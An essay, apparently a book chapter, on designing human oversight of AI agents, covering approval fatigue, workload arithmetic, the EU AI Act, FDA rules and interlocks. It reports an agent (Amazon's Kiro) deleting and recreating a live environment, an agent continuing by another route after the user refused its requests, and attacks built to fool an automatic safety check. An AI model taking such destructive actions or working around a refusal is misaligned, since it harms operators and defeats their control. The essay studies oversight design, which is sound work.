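American courts divide the blame after each crash. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is an attempt to settle much of it in advance. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government has to authorise it, and a company has to take legal responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. Regulators pursue the company instead. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

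Under an earlier act, from 2018, people injured in a crash caused by a self-driving car don't have to prove who was at fault. The insurer pays them and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 act also makes it an offence to market a system as self-driving without authorisation, which addresses the complaint that names like "Autopilot" mislead drivers.

The act moves liability away from the driver only when the car no longer depends on a person's attention. Someone using BlueCruise in Britain must watch the road constantly and is still the driver in law, with full liability for a missed obstacle, even though people are bad at sustained monitoring.

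The handover remains a weak point. A self-driving car may prompt the user-in-charge to take over, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. A limit based on the average takeover time would make drivers who take over more slowly legally responsible before they were ready. Much depends on the detailed regulations. Parliament passed the act in May 2024, but the immunity does not yet apply, and the government has planned to have the full scheme in operation only in the second half of 2027.

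## Designing human supervision of automated and AI systems

British law treats a person as the driver as long as the car needs someone to watch it. AI agents are putting many office workers in a similar position. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by itself, such as writing and running software. A person monitors it and can correct or stop it. That person is an operator, like a pilot or a train controller, and needs the same five things to act correctly: a goal, a way to act, an accurate process model, feedback and enough time.

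### Requirements for the post

An employer can turn those conditions into six questions to answer before giving anyone the job.

| Question | Requirement | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| What can the supervisor see? | The system's real state, and what its next action will change | The valve light at Three Mile Island |
| What can the supervisor stop or reverse? | A control that works at once, without special knowledge | The autopilot on the *Aratere* |
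| How long does a decision take? | Enough time for slow supervisors as well as average ones | Boeing's assumptions about MCAS |
| How many systems does one person watch? | Total checking time well below working time | The board operator at Texas City |
| What keeps the skill alive? | Regular practice at doing the task and finding faults | Airline pilots flying without a map display |
| Who gains from an intervention? | No loss to the supervisor for stopping in good faith | The late airline crew that rushed its approach |

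Employers probably neglect the last question most. When a supervisor halts a system, everyone notices the delay, but nobody sees any harm this prevented. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that productivity targets make this worse when they reward quick acceptance of an AI's output. Airlines have dealt with the same problem by not questioning pilots who break off a landing.

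*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter list of conditions by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. A supervisor is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control and the right motives. The first two correspond to conditions that Leveson took from control theory. Self-control and motives depend partly on the person. An employer can influence them through working hours and rewards, but a drunk supervisor will be ineffective however well the control room is designed.

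An employer could give supervisors practice by planting errors in an AI system's output. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners see threats far more often than passengers carry them. The employer could also measure how many planted errors a supervisor catches, though a reliable measurement takes many of them. A supervisor who misses 5 per cent of errors has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row, so an employer needs roughly that many catches without a miss to be confident that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent.

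### The Dagstuhl framework

Gaube and colleagues wrote their paper after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They consider oversight effective if harm becomes rarer or less severe, so appointing a supervisor is not enough.

The framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task, like Mackworth's clock test. The supervisor must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the supervisor also needs the authority and skill to act, and the situation must still allow action.

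They also divide supervision into layers. A radiologist may correct one wrong scan report in real time, while a developer looks for trends over weeks and a compliance officer enforces the rules. The layers matter because some faults show up only across many cases. If an AI system's error rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent, a radiologist who reads 20 of its reports a day would see about two errors a day instead of one, which could easily be chance. Someone who reviews 1,000 reports would find about 100 errors instead of 50.

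Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, as may have happened at Atocha. This suggests that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but it doesn't yet show that supervisors who work under such a plan catch more errors.

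### Twelve agents and one supervisor

An employer can check the workload with simple arithmetic before anyone starts. Suppose one person supervises 12 AI agents, and each asks for approval 10 times an hour. That makes 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, the supervisor can check 40 an hour, a third of the total. In general, the load is

ρ = k × r × c ÷ 3,600

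where k is the number of agents, r the requests each makes per hour and c the seconds needed for a check. Here ρ is 3, so the job needs three people who never pause.

Even a load below 1 can cause long waits, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the agents do other work in the meantime, the average wait before a check begins is

W = ρ × c ÷ 2(1 − ρ)

| Agents | Checking work per hour | Share checked properly | Average wait |
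|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | All | 45 seconds |
| 3 | 45 minutes | All | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 4 | 60 minutes | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 12 | 180 minutes | One third | Keeps growing |

If a supervisor of 12 agents has time to review only a third of their requests properly, the supervisor has to let the queue grow, approve the other two-thirds unread, or give each request a third of the attention it needs. If dangerous requests look like all the others, checking a third of the requests at random will catch, on average, at most a third of the dangerous ones.

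Faas and colleagues gave participants in four workshops a similar load, with 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The usual remedy is for agents to request approval less often. Many agents can work in a sandbox, which prevents a program from affecting anything outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools, including OpenAI's Codex, that automatically approve actions inside the sandbox and request approval only for those that cross its boundary. If nine in ten requests were for actions inside the sandbox, checking the 12 agents would take 18 minutes an hour.

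Choosing a more accurate AI system may help less than expected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. The system that needed less review was presumably better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful.

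### What users do with permission requests

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. This approval rate doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect checker would still approve 99.9 per cent.

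A better test is to present a dangerous command and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

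These figures are probably somewhat too low for ordinary work, because the testers were not using their own files and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the requests with an automatic check. But even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often, most would still get through.

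Software developers reviewing AI-written code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that the share of GitHub Copilot's code that reviewers approved rose by 9.1 percentage points as they reviewed more of it. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more lenient towards three of them by similar amounts, which suggests that the rise came from a change in the reviewers rather than better code. The paper warns that this comparison included few people.

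The wording of approval requests also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The user sees the command but not its effect, much as the operators at Three Mile Island could see that a signal had gone to the valve but not whether the valve had closed.

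### Looking without finding

People who check an AI system's work often still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success varied greatly between tasks while their confidence stayed the same, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked enough.

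Better displays have not yet solved the problem of people missing an AI agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the standard list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An employer who measured only speed and user satisfaction would have missed this lack of improvement.

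Experts working on their own subject also miss a lot. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a human worked with a lead AI agent and several subordinate ones. The human caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the subordinate agents' errors. These figures understate the human's value, because other agents caught many errors first. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human noticed when a result made no physical sense.

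### Two checks that fail together

A person who catches few errors is still useful if they are the ones the machine misses. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this case for using imperfect AI systems in laboratories. If an AI system misses 30 per cent of hazards and a person misses 20 per cent, and their errors are independent, both miss

0.30 × 0.20 = 6%

But the two may fail together, as Shell's 11 controls did. Suppose the person misses 60 per cent of the hazards that the AI misses. Both then miss

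0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

A person working alone misses 20 per cent, and the AI reduces that only to 18 per cent. Anyone who stops looking and relies entirely on the AI will miss 30 per cent, more than they would alone. Radpour acknowledges that errors become most dangerous when people defer to the machine.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a statement deceptive. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. In one condition, participants saw up to three possible answers from an AI model, with reasons, in random order.

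The table compares these results with Anthropic's test, in which its automatic check judged the same commands as the testers.

| | AI wrong | People wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30% | 20% | 6% | 18% |
| Shi, people alone | 34.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% |
| Shi, people shown AI answers | 34.7% | 38.3% | 13.3% | 27.6% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 11.0% | 86.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

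People working alone were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong. When they could see the AI's suggestions, this fell to 20.6 per cent. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions the AI got right. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that the supervisors had become worse at correcting the AI's errors. The comparison was not randomised, but a second form of AI help produced a similar drop.

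In Anthropic's test, the automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. Adding the testers' review to the automatic check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The people in Shi's study did far better on the AI's errors, perhaps because judging was their only task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to complete coding work.

Pairing an AI model with a second model is not necessarily better than pairing it with a person. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more than a model's and a person's. If somebody could always pick the right answer when either partner had it, a person and a model would score about 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for two models. No known method picks that well, and the methods that Shi and colleagues tried did no better on average than the better of the two partners alone.

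Until then, it seems sensible for supervisors to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, which protects the independence of the check, and to examine some cases the AI has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the second precaution for American food assistance. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary reviews raised the number to 25. When the AI flagged those errors perfectly, the numbers were 21 and 27, so the combined method depended less on the AI's performance.

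### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that makes such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
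- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. As with Spain's double validation of rail orders, a second check adds little unless it is independent of the first.

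Article 14 deals fairly well with what the supervisor can see and stop, the first two questions in the table of requirements. But it doesn't limit how many systems one person may watch or set a minimum time for a decision. A court could decide that nobody oversees 12 agents "effectively" at 30 seconds a request, but an employer can't learn that from the text. The duty to keep supervisors aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

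The article does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the rules to these dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. Those standards could supply the missing detail on time and workload.

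### Clinical software when time is short

The United States uses human review differently in medicine. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug and device regulator, interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

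1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

AI that marks growths during a colonoscopy fails the first criterion, so the FDA regulates it however carefully the doctor checks.

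The fourth criterion depends on how much time the doctor has. A doctor choosing a drug for long-term high blood pressure can read the software's reasons and look up the evidence, but a doctor warned that a patient is about to collapse has no time to do either. The FDA's 2022 guidance therefore automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a regulated device. In January 2026 the agency removed most of that language, according to the National Law Review, and made time pressure and the degree of automation factors in judging the fourth criterion. The old rule remains in at least one place, possibly by oversight, and AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* advises that time-critical software is still regulated. The current guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version issued on 6 January and is not legally binding.

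The FDA still expects more automation bias when clinicians have too little time to consider other information, according to a legal note republished by Mondaq. The American approach is sound in principle. Lighter regulation can be justified when a clinician can check the software's advice, but the software needs more scrutiny when the clinician has no time to do so. However, having the information and the time doesn't ensure that a busy doctor will use them, as the studies of AI agents show.

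### Does required oversight just supply someone to blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. People cannot reliably perform the checks the policies assign them, yet the requirement makes a flawed system seem acceptable because a person appears to be in charge. When the system does harm, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought it and the company that built it.

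When people supervise an AI system, a failure can easily be labelled "user error", as happened after an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions.

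Amazon's explanation may well be correct, but it describes the operator's environment. Somebody gave a role more access than it needed, and nothing prevented an agent with that role from deleting a live system. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In March 2026, after further incidents, the company said that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting.

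Defenders of human oversight can reply to Green that people do catch errors that machines miss. Shi's raters were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 per cent of all questions. Even a weak check is worth having if it takes little time or money and nobody relies on it, but people do rely on it. If a human check stops 14 per cent of dangerous actions, and because of it the designer omits an interlock that would have stopped 90 per cent, the human check has made the system much more dangerous.

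Another reply is that supervision has purposes besides catching errors. When a computer refuses someone a benefit, that person needs an official with the authority to hear an appeal and reverse the decision. This is a good argument for appeals, where the official has time and hears a specific complaint, but not for having an official approve hundreds of automated decisions a day.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. This would be slow, and for a new system the evidence may not exist yet. Green's objection to human oversight applies only to oversight that nobody has tested. An agency that plants errors and publishes the share its staff catch has a good answer to Green if that share is high.

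### Interlocks, safe defaults and authority to stop

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's ideas to AI. They criticize many approaches to AI safety for shifting responsibility to front-line developers and users, and argue that removing a hazard from the design is better than controlling it. For AI agents, there are several ways to rely less on a person's approval.

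| Arrangement | What the person does | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Judges every request | Requests are few and clear | Approval fatigue |
| Interlock | Nothing during operation | The designer can name the forbidden action | Unforeseen dangers |
| Safe default | Decides on exceptions | Most work fits inside a boundary | A boundary in the wrong place |
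| Authority only to stop | Watches and interrupts | Harm develops slowly or is reversible | The harm may be done first |

An interlock can be as simple as an account that lacks permission to delete live data. Anthropic's automatic check is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. This is less reliable than a missing permission, because the program first has to recognise the action. The check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and 7 per cent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research devised to fool it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

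*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes safe defaults in a system for scientific computing. The agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change the settings that limit its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has switched off routine confirmations.

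A safe default requires a safe state, and some systems don't have one. A car can stop in its lane, but an insulin pump that stops is safe only for a short time. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and new copies unusable. Designers can often create a safe state by having the agent work on a separate copy that a person can discard.

Authority only to stop asks less of the supervisor, as with the sailor on the aircraft carrier. The supervisor doesn't have to know the right action, only that the current one looks wrong. If stopping costs C, and continuing carries a probability p of a loss L, it pays to stop when

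p × L > C

If a delay costs $100 and could prevent a $100,000 loss, stopping the system is justified when the chance of that loss is more than one in 1,000. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved on their own towards stepping in when they suspect a problem instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a finding that they approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often.

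The stop has to end the whole task, not just one step. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had meant to set. Speed is a harder problem, because an agent can delete thousands of files before a person has read the first line of its log. Reviewing the finished work would also be too late, which is one reason *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls for supervision during execution. When an action is both fast and irreversible, a person has time to intervene only if an interlock holds the action or the agent asks for approval first.

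Supervisors might pay more attention to such requests if each one covered a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans. If each of the 12 agents presented one plan an hour and each plan took three minutes to read carefully, the supervisor would spend 36 minutes an hour reading and could use some of the remaining time to watch what the agents did.
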